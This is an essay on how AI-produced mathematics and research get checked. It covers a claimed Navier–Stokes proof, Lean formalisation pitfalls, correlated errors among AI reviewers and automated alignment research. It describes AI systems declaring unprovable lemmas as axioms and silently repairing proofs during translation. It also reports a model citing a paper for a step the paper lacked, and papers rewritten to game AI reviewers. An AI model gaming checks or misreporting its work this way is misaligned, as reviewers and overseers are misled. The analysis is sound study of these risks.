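The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that it can. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model had found a proof after 88 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version.

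The institute's official description lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, in which a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without such a force. Therefore, even if OpenAI has solved the problem as officially stated, the question that most interests many specialists remains open.

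Outside mathematicians had apparently not read OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof when the company announced it. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had described the result on a call with journalists without publishing it. The first headlines relied entirely on the company's word, though the paper and the Lean code appeared soon afterwards (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*).

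Two of the people best able to judge the proof, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, were competing with its authors. They had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year. They posted their own results, with Lean proofs, the day before OpenAI's announcement, and held back another result because they had not finished verifying it. OpenAI says it offered to show them all its prompts and, later, the proof.

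Buckmaster told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that circumstantial evidence suggested OpenAI, or its agents, knew far more about his and Alpöge's work than the company admitted. He had said in an earlier statement, quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), that he was making no accusation. OpenAI denies having seen any of their work before they released it. It recognises their priority on one of the related problems, and says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute is about credit and does not affect whether the theorem is true. But it made the release a race, and Buckmaster says he and Alpöge also published before their papers were properly written.

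### Readers, Lean and other people's word

Within two weeks, most mathematicians who spoke to reporters believed that OpenAI's theorem was correct, but hardly any of their confidence came from reading the proof. In September, Gamburd (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that, as far as anyone had said publicly, no human had read all 166 pages. The Lean version is 616,000 lines long.

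Some mathematicians had read the paper closely enough to judge the writing. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, and Buckmaster called it "terribly written". James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that people had found it very difficult to gain any understanding from it. By contrast, Terence Tao recorded that Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his work with Alpöge to him by telephone in half an hour, according to Gamburd. A specialist who has heard the main ideas can consider whether they ought to work, which is a different kind of check from running a program.

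Gómez-Serrano based his confidence on Lean. He told NPR that the code had compiled as expected and that the community therefore seemed to agree that the result was correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) gave the same reason on the day of the announcement. Successful compilation is good evidence, and probably better than a few days of reading by a tired expert. But everyone who runs the code is relying on the same evidence, so their endorsements are not independent.

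Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the formal statement in Lean differs in some important way from the real problem. If a thousand people run the code successfully, the chance is still 1 per cent. If two people separately compare the formal statement with the official wording and find no mismatch, and each would catch one 80 per cent of the time, the chance drops to about 0.04 per cent.

Other statements came from organisations and people who had presumably relied on someone else's judgement. On 10 September, the European Mathematical Society called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics, though it wrote only that the problem "may finally have been resolved" (*EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement*, 2026). Two days is very little time to work through the paper. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the approach the proof uses with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, was more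 careful, telling Howlett, "If it's done, that will be a big surprise for us" (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Maynard, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and the mathematical community. They were objecting to how companies behave, but an outsider who saw their names beside a famous result could easily think all 25 had approved it.

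OpenAI responded on 21 September by announcing an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help review and publish new results. One member is Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement. The company said the group would not advise it on how quickly to pursue new findings. Some of the critics thus gained a say in how OpenAI releases its work, but the arrangement does not require them to vouch for any proof.

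The Clay Institute also reacted within a week. Gamburd quotes it as referring to a problem that had "apparently been settled", which does not confirm the result. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding the prize, so it could not do so before late 2028. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

### How an AI-written Lean proof can mislead

A small slip in the formal statement could make the Navier–Stokes problem trivial, just as a careless definition of a packing would for the Kepler conjecture. The equations relate a fluid's velocity u and pressure p to its viscosity ν and the outside force f. Someone could write down any incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite at time T, and then define the force as whatever makes the equation balance:

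f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu.

The flow is then a solution by construction. But the force normally also becomes infinite at time T, so this shows only that an infinite force produces an infinite speed. The official problem rules out this trick by requiring the force to stay smooth for all time. If a Lean statement required smoothness only before time T, Lean would accept the trick as a complete proof.

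OpenAI says its proof avoids this because the terms on the right become enormous but cancel exactly, leaving a smooth force. No one has reported such a slip in the proof's formal statement, which a specialist can check without reading all 616,000 lines.

Added axioms are easier to find. Lean accepts without proof any statement that an author declares as an axiom, and its keyword "sorry" fills a gap in the same way. Researchers often do this openly, as both teams did with the two older theorems in the unit distance proof. An AI system could also declare a lemma it can't prove as an axiom, and the code would still compile. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did something similar when it attributed an unproved step to a paper that did not contain it. However, Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so a reader who asks for the list only has to judge whether the extra ones are true.

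The hardest fault to notice is a mismatch between the Lean proof and the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed how easily this happens. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model returned a correct Lean proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who heard only that the proof had compiled would conclude that the written argument was sound.

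They then compared parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the corresponding code and found further differences.

| Claim | Written proof | Lean version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x³ − x² − x + 1 is not negative for x ≥ −1 | Wrong factorisation | Right factorisation |
| The squared entries of a symmetric matrix have a non-negative sum (the trace of its square) | Changes to a basis that makes the matrix diagonal | Adds up the squares directly |
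| Navier–Stokes paper, bound on the first m derivatives of a function | Uses m + 4 derivatives of the input | Uses m + 5 derivatives |
| Navier–Stokes paper, bound on an effect of pressure | Depends on one quantity | Depends on that quantity and a second one |

In the third row, the Lean bound is weaker because it requires a smoother input. Both proofs need an infinite series to have a finite sum. The paper uses terms that shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, while the Lean code uses the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative. The weaker bound was evidently enough to reach the final theorem. In the fourth row, the two bounds are hard to compare, and their proofs use different arguments.

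Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they don't claim that anything in the paper is wrong, but they conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other paper. Review matters most to people who want to build on the paper. A mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound for a different problem is relying on a statement that no program has checked, in a paper that few people have read closely. The people who used Voevodsky's lemma took the same risk, and were lucky that a weaker version was enough.

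Mismatches can arise without any intention to mislead, because an AI system required to produce code that compiles will succeed more often if it repairs what does not work. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that Gauss, a translation system from the start-up Math, Inc., can detect and correct minor errors in the papers it formalises. This helps the author if the system lists its corrections, but if it does not, the compiled code certifies an argument that nobody has written out in words.

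Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so faithful translation cannot be automated for every text. A person can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as they did themselves.

OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The same article reports that Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told a Royal Society meeting in late October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job. Two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the paper.

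### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

In September, OpenAI claimed to have resolved more than 100 long-standing problems without saying which ones, and mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in an online repository. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

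About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a representative said about half of the work was published without full verification. OpenAI had consulted its advisory group about how to release the work. The group did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, though readers who saw its name in the announcement might well have assumed that it had.

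Errors came to light quickly, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, and both could be right. The company acted within a day and keeps the earlier versions public, so readers can see what changed.

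There seems to be no public count of how many manuscripts outsiders have examined. Individual reports cover small samples and conflict. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, whereas Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

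If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results lack a Lean proof. At First Proof's rate of about a day and a half per solution, refereeing each of them once would take more than 320 days of expert time, even if no proof exceeded First Proof's 12-page limit. Specialists will naturally start with the famous problems, so the obscure results may go unchecked until somebody needs one.

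Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. This is plausible even if OpenAI screened the proofs well. Suppose the model really solved 335 of the 4,000 problems, and OpenAI accepted a wrong proof for only 1 per cent of the other 3,665. The release would contain about 37 wrong results out of 372. If none of the wrong results had a Lean proof, roughly one in six of the results without Lean proofs would be wrong. An outsider can't do this calculation properly without knowing how the model failed on the remaining problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems it could not solve, which he says is how open science works. The company has published statistics on its attempts, but not the prompts.

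The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the release marked the start of a new era and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI says it wants to help mathematics advance, and it has promised money for workshops and conferences where researchers can study the results. This funding may well be the most useful part of its offer, because too few people have time to read the results.

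### A proof that only a committee can see

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It published what its model had written about the Kakeya conjecture, on the space a needle needs to turn round in, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how fast algorithms can be. The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics and is the subject of another Clay problem. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, but the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it.

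This secrecy protects mathematicians from another enormous text that nobody has examined, and it gives the committee a chance to stop a bad proof before others rely on it. Critics at the Royal Society meeting objected that it makes needless errors more likely, because outsiders can't read the paper and look for mistakes such as a wrong sign. OpenAI also announced the result before the committee was convinced.

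## When every checker consults the same AI

Few people have time to read hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, so many researchers will ask an AI system whether a proof is correct before relying on it. If they all ask the same system, they all start from the same piece of evidence. This shared signal can stop a group from pooling what its members know even sooner than colleagues' visible verdicts do.

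### One verdict that everyone sees

In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a shared signal to the sequential model. They had warning labels on news stories in mind, but the model fits the AI-written proof equally well. An AI system gives one verdict, which is correct with probability α, and every checker sees it. Each checker also has a private signal, which is correct with probability q, and sees the earlier checkers' verdicts. The AI's errors are independent of the checkers' errors.

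Suppose the AI approves the proof. If the first checker's own signal is unfavourable, their odds that the proof is correct are

α/(1−α) × (1−q)/q,

which is at least 1 whenever α is at least q. (Lu and colleagues assume that a tied checker sides with the AI.) The first checker therefore approves whatever their own reading suggested. The second checker learns nothing from that approval and faces the same decision, and so does everyone after. No private signal ever affects a verdict.

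With q = 0.7 again, if the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, its approval gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the proof. A first checker with doubts lowers those odds to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, and so still approves. Everyone else approves too, so a wrong approval by the AI always becomes the consensus.

If the AI is right only 65 per cent of the time, its approval is worth 1.9 to 1. A first checker with doubts now has odds of 0.8 to 1 and rejects the proof, so the first verdict carries information. Suppose the AI has approved a wrong proof. With probability 0.3, the first checker's signal is also mistaken, and that approval on top of the AI's outweighs any later doubt. With probability 0.7 the first checker rejects the proof. A second rejection then outweighs the AI and starts a correct cascade, while an approval cancels the first rejection and leaves the group where it began. If x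 is the chance that the group ends up approving the wrong proof, then

x = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × x,

which gives x = 0.3/0.79, or about 38 per cent. The general formula is (1−q)/(1−q+q²). It does not contain α, so a mistaken approval is just as likely to prevail if the AI is usually right 51 per cent of the time as if it is right 69 per cent of the time.

An AI that is more accurate than any single checker can still make the group less accurate. With α = 0.8, the group copies the AI and is right 80 per cent of the time. If the checkers treated the same AI as slightly less reliable than themselves, they would be right 83 per cent of the time, because they could sometimes use their own readings to overturn its mistakes. Copying is better only when the AI is right more than about 84 per cent of the time. Without an AI, the group would be right between 70 and 84 per cent of the time, depending on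 how checkers handle ties.

Twenty approvals that follow an approval by the AI are also weak evidence. With α = 0.8, the approvals of the AI and all twenty checkers together are 4-to-1 evidence, the same as the AI's approval alone. With α = 0.65, they are slightly stronger evidence, 4.3 to 1, because the first checker's approval adds to the AI's.

The threshold depends on how accurate the checkers believe the AI to be. If the AI is right only 55 per cent of the time but they all think it is more accurate than they are, the group is also right 55 per cent of the time. If they had discounted its verdict, they would have been right about 77 per cent of the time. Underrating a good AI usually does less harm, because it only wastes some of the AI's information.

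### How people weighed an AI's verdict on the news

To see how people behave in practice, Lu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people in groups of eleven judged, one after another, whether a news story was real or fake. The experiment had 480 groups and 40 stories. A third of the groups had no AI, a third saw an AI's verdict before forming their own impression, and a third saw it afterwards. The AI was right about 75 per cent of the stories, and people on their own were right about 51.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

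At those accuracies, people should have given the AI's verdict as much weight as about 18 private impressions, and always followed it. But the average person gave it as much weight as 6.1 earlier participants' judgements if they saw it before recording their own impression, and 3.5 if they saw it afterwards. Those who saw it afterwards gave it only about half as much weight as their own impression. This overconfidence kept most groups from copying the AI outright. All eleven people agreed with it in only 4 per cent of the groups that saw it first and 12 per cent of those that saw it later.

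People varied widely around this average. Among those who saw the AI's verdict after forming an impression, about 20 per cent gave it at least as much weight as their own view, and about 46 per cent clearly favoured their own view. For the rest, the data were inconclusive. Seeing the AI's verdict also made groups more likely to adopt its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the majority was right in 33 to 38 per cent of the groups that saw its verdict, compared with about 54 per cent of the groups without an AI.

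Experts judging research could fall on either side of the threshold. First Proof's referees were probably right at least 94 per cent of the time about short proofs whose human solutions they knew, so they would have had good reason to trust their own reading over most AI verdicts. An expert who has a few days for 400 pages may be much less accurate than the AI. Someone who would be right 95 per cent of the time after a month's work may not read the proof at all once the AI has approved it, so which side an expert falls on depends on the reading they actually do.

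Experts also have an advantage over the news readers, who saw only a verdict. An AI review of a proof can give reasons, and a specialist can check a step the AI calls false without knowing how reliable the AI is. This helps more when the AI objects than when it approves, because a report of no errors gives the specialist nothing specific to check.

### More papers and the same amount of attention

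Researchers turn to AI partly because they have too much to read. In Kuhle's model, such readers check only authors with middling reputations. With the earlier values (V = 1 for a correct result, D = 2 for the damage from an incorrect one, and c = 0.3 for a check), they check authors whose reputations are between 0.3 and 0.85.

The cost of a check depends on how much there is to read. A field has a fixed amount of attention, so when more papers compete for it, checking one means giving up a more valuable check elsewhere. Cheaper writing therefore raises the cost of checking, even if a check takes no longer than before. The lower cutoff, c/V, rises and the upper one, 1 − c/D, falls until they meet at

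c = VD/(V+D) = 2/3.

From then on, readers check nothing. They use a paper if its author's reputation is at least 2/3 and ignore it otherwise.

The range of authors whose papers get checked can shrink quickly. Suppose reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and authors gain as much from having a paper used as from writing it. If the effort of writing falls by 81 per cent, the effort of a check rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Authors with reputations between 0.3 and 0.6 then lose their readers, and readers believe those between 0.7 and 0.85 without checking. The field produces nearly five times as many papers but checks the same number, so the share it checks falls from 59 to 12 per cent.

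Real increases have been smaller, at least at one journal. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that submissions to *Organization Science* have risen 42 per cent since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The journal's editors reject most of these submissions, many at the first screening.

### When a summary repeats the AI's error

A reader who can't keep up may ask an AI to summarise what the literature concludes. Kuhle treats such a summary as a majority vote. A share s of the papers simply adopt one AI's answer. The authors of the rest work independently, and each is right with probability q. When the AI is wrong, the papers with the right answer make up (1−s)q of the total, which is a majority only if

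s < 1 − 1/(2q).

For q = 0.8, the limit is 0.375. If 30 papers in 100 repeat the AI's wrong answer, on average 56 of the 70 independent papers are right, so the summary is correct. If 40 papers repeat it, only 48 of the other 60 are right, so the summary is wrong. In a large literature, the summary is therefore almost always right when the share of papers repeating the AI's answer is below the limit. Above the limit, it is right only when the AI is, and when the AI is wrong, everyone who reads the summary makes the same mistake.

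AI refereeing lowers the limit. Suppose a journal's AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer but only a share r of those that disagree. When the AI is wrong, the papers it filters out are mostly the correct ones, and the limit becomes

1 − 1/(q(1+r)).

If the referee accepts only half the papers that disagree with the AI, the limit falls from 37.5 to about 17 per cent. In the example with 30 copied papers, 28 of the 56 correct papers would be published, along with all 44 wrong ones. If the referee accepts fewer than a quarter of the papers that disagree, most published papers will repeat the AI's error even if nobody used AI to write one.

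These limits apply to papers that repeat the AI's answer, not to every paper written with its help. If half of the AI-assisted papers report an independent answer, the share of AI-assisted papers can reach 75 per cent before the summary fails. Kuhle also assumes that the AI referee rejects correct and incorrect dissent equally often. An AI that can follow a good argument should accept correct dissent more often, which would raise the limit. But the independent papers may share errors, as work by people with the same training often does, and that would make the summary less reliable.

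### Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

Using several AI systems would solve much of the problem if they made different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In another dataset, of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

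Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, better tools will make fewer mistakes, but a second tool will catch a smaller share of them. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the pattern, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

An AI that checks another AI's work also misses the errors they share. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

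More recent tests found similar overlaps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so the vote sometimes missed a right answer that was available.

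*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of checks, the three models are worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1.3. The figure may be too pessimistic for research, since even good forecasters err together when something unlikely happens, whereas a proof is either valid or not. But the same work puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

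### How similar AI reviews are

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. When the researchers paired each criticism by one AI reviewer with each criticism by another, 21 per cent of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3 per cent for two human reviewers.

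Some of this gap arises because AI reviewers made only about four criticisms each, while human reviewers made about nine. Shorter lists produce a higher percentage of matching pairs for the same degree of overlap. Cutting the human lists to about four criticisms would roughly double the human figure, to about 6 per cent, so most of the gap would remain.

Overlap alone doesn't show that AI reviewers share errors, because two reviewers who find the same real flaw also overlap. The weaknesses the scientists noticed are more worrying. AI reviewers often misunderstood a subfield's conventions, lost track of material in long papers and supplements, and exaggerated minor problems. Human reviewers did not share these weaknesses. An AI reviewer that loses track of long documents would be a poor guide to a 400-page proof, and a second one with the same weakness would not help much.

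The study also found that 60 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 per cent for the human reviewer the scientists rated best on each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms made a point that no human had raised, and more than 80 per cent of these were correct. An AI reviewer repeated a human's criticisms barely more often than another human did. So adding one AI reviewer to a human panel provides a useful extra check, but a second or third adds much less.

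*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in review scores. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The researchers also had an AI rewrite 60 papers to please an AI reviewer, without any new experiments. This cost about 25 cents a paper and raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The same method worked on AI reviewers from two companies, so an author could influence many AI reviews at once, which would be difficult with human reviewers.

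Other comparisons seem more favourable. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 504 conference papers were closer to the human average than another human reviewer's were. But a reviewer who gives everything a middling score will rarely be far from the average. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from three companies used a narrower part of the scale than human reviewers did. The models also differed in leniency, and Gemini scored some rejected papers quite highly. Even so, a strict reviewer and a lenient one can miss the same flaw.

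### How many reviews come from AI

Baumann and colleagues examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. Detection software had labelled 21 per cent of them as AI-generated. Papers had about four reviews each, so if the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, roughly one paper in five had at least two of them. An editor who treated those reviews as separate opinions could easily have counted one opinion twice.

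The editors of *Organization Science* found some AI use in more than 30 per cent of reviews, according to WashU. Those reviews contained more about theory and less about data. If reviewers elsewhere use AI the same way, they could be even less likely to raise problems like those in the MIT materials paper.

AI-written text doesn't always mean that the AI made the judgement. In a survey by IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, reviewers most commonly used AI to improve the grammar and flow of reviews they had already written. News Ghana's *Artificial Intelligence Reshapes Scientific Peer Review as Adoption Surges* describes the publisher Frontiers' 2025 survey of 1,645 researchers, in which 53 per cent of reviewers used AI tools but only about 19 per cent used them to assess methods, statistics or experimental design. Detection software can't distinguish a human opinion polished by AI from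 an opinion that came from the AI, so the 21 per cent figure doesn't measure how many reviewers relied on an AI's verdict. The software would also miss a reviewer who asked an AI for a verdict and wrote it up by hand.

### Different tools, earlier verdicts and open archives

Lu and colleagues simulated what happens if each checker gets a separate AI verdict instead of a shared one. The simulated group had 60 people, some of whom gave the AI too much weight and others too little. Separate verdicts raised the group's accuracy from 85 to 99 per cent when the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, and from 77 to 88 per cent when it was right 60 per cent of the time.

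The simulation assumes that the separate verdicts have independent errors, but those of existing AI systems don't. If each tool is right 85 per cent of the time and half its errors are on proofs that every tool misjudges, all the tools will give the same wrong verdict on 7.5 per cent of proofs. Giving the tools different jobs might help more than buying them from different companies, because different methods have different weaknesses even if the same model carries them out. One tool could look for counterexamples, another could compare each citation with its source, and a third could translate the key lemma into Lean.

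Checkers can also record a verdict before they consult the AI. The news experiment supports this, since people gave the AI's verdict more weight when they saw it first. If checkers work separately as well, their first verdicts are as informative as those of Banerjee's isolated group, whatever the AI's verdict is. They could then read the AI's report and publish a second verdict, so that readers could see what had changed their minds. ICLR tried something similar in 2025 by giving reviewers AI feedback on reviews they had already written. According to Baumann and colleagues, 27 per cent of the reviewers who received it updated their reviews.

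Delaying the AI's verdict is not enough if checkers can still see one another's verdicts. In Lu and colleagues' model, an AI more accurate than the checkers redirects every later checker, however late it appears. Having checkers record their own verdicts before seeing the AI's also slows the check, because the AI could have pointed them to a doubtful page on the first day.

Rules about AI use are also hard to enforce. ICML, another large AI conference, put hidden watermarks in papers in 2026 and found that about 1 per cent of reviews broke a no-AI rule that the reviewers had accepted. It rejected 497 papers as a result. NeurIPS has since begun an experiment that randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. This should give better evidence of how AI affects experts than the news experiment did.

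Lu and colleagues also suggest calling in an expert when a group is slow to agree, because a wrong AI verdict tends to delay agreement. At q = 0.7, the average delay is only about half a verdict, which would be hard to notice. If the first checker follows the AI, there is no delay.

Kuhle's remedy is an archive of unrefereed preprints for AI summaries to draw on. In the example where an AI referee accepts half of the dissenting papers, this would raise the limit on copied papers from 17 per cent back to 37.5 per cent. If more than 37.5 per cent of the papers repeated the AI's answer, the archive would not help unless the summary could identify the copies and give them less weight. If 60 per cent were copies, each would have to count for less than 0.4 of an independent paper.

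Open archives also receive AI-written material. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, after a surge of AI-generated submissions. Kuhle points out that this brings back the filter that preprints are meant to avoid. AI-written text is also a problem in comments on preprints. Sansing (2026) writes in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, has found reviews that seem to use AI without declaring it. Other reviewers declare their AI use but publish several reviews very quickly.

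### When AI makes checking cheaper

In Kuhle's model, easier checking can reverse the effect of easier writing, because the range of authors whom readers check depends on the effort of writing relative to the attention a check takes. In the worked case, the effort of writing fell by 81 per cent. If each check also took 81 per cent less attention, readers would still check authors between 0.3 and 0.85. A greater saving would widen the range, so unknown authors would find readers again and readers would check well-known ones more. With a saving of 89 per cent, readers could check every paper.

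AI reviewers may already be good enough to make such savings worthwhile. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were by AI rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

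The largest trial so far added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers under full review at the AAAI conference in 2026. Human reviewers could not have added a review to every paper as easily. Baumann and colleagues report that participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors themselves.

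A shared AI check can therefore be very useful, even though it counts as only one check however many people rely on it. If it found 60 per cent of errors and ran on every paper, it would catch far more than perfect human readers who had time for only 12 per cent of papers, provided the errors were spread evenly. But everyone who relied on that AI would miss the same remaining 40 per cent. To find those errors, people would have to read papers that the AI had passed, ideally before seeing its report.

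## Who has checked AI-produced alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Some alignment researchers want to hand much of this work to AI systems, whose findings would help people decide whether the next AI systems are safe to use. A mistaken sign-off could do more harm here than in mathematics, where a false theorem mostly damages the papers that depend on it.

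Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues for automating alignment research mainly because human researchers may run out of time. Learning to safely build an AI far more capable than people may take a huge amount of research, and AI systems could speed up capabilities work while safety research still depends on slow and scarce humans. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems that can do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks building these systems is easier than building a safe superintelligence directly, and that people could still supervise their work.

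### What others can rerun and what they can only argue about

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model agrees with a user who is wrong, and anyone with the model and the test can measure that again. Other research resembles ordinary science. If a team reports that training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave in unrelated ways, other teams can repeat the training and test their own explanations.

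Neither kind of check is available for what he calls conceptual research when people need to judge it, so they can only think about it and argue. Such research includes much of the theory of how an AI might deceive its developers. It also includes at least part of any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), because someone has to judge what the separate test results show together.

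Sign-off matters most for conceptual work. If a fix fails when someone reruns the test, that failure outweighs any number of approvals. A safety case may face no such test before a company has to decide whether to release the system, so outsiders have little to judge it by except who approved it. In the sequential model, a little public evidence is enough to break a cascade, but for a safety case, that evidence might arrive only after the release.

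Measurements also depend on judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), points out that even routine testing involves deciding which behaviours to look for and how to read a transcript. It adds that an overall safety assessment could even rest on a survey of research staff, and cites one in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers from staff who have read the same internal reports and discussed them with each other are not independent checks, however many staff respond.

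### Ten failures with a score

The best evidence that AI systems can do useful alignment research comes from work on failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such failures to fix, one at a time. These included stating something the model knows to be false, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and answering confidently when unsure. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

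For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the code for rule-breaking. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

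The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 60 to 90 per cent honest answers has closed 75 per cent of the gap to 100. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the gap closed across them. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests has an arithmetic mean of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent, and a method that leaves any test at or below its baseline scores zero. This makes it hard to win by overfitting a single test. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

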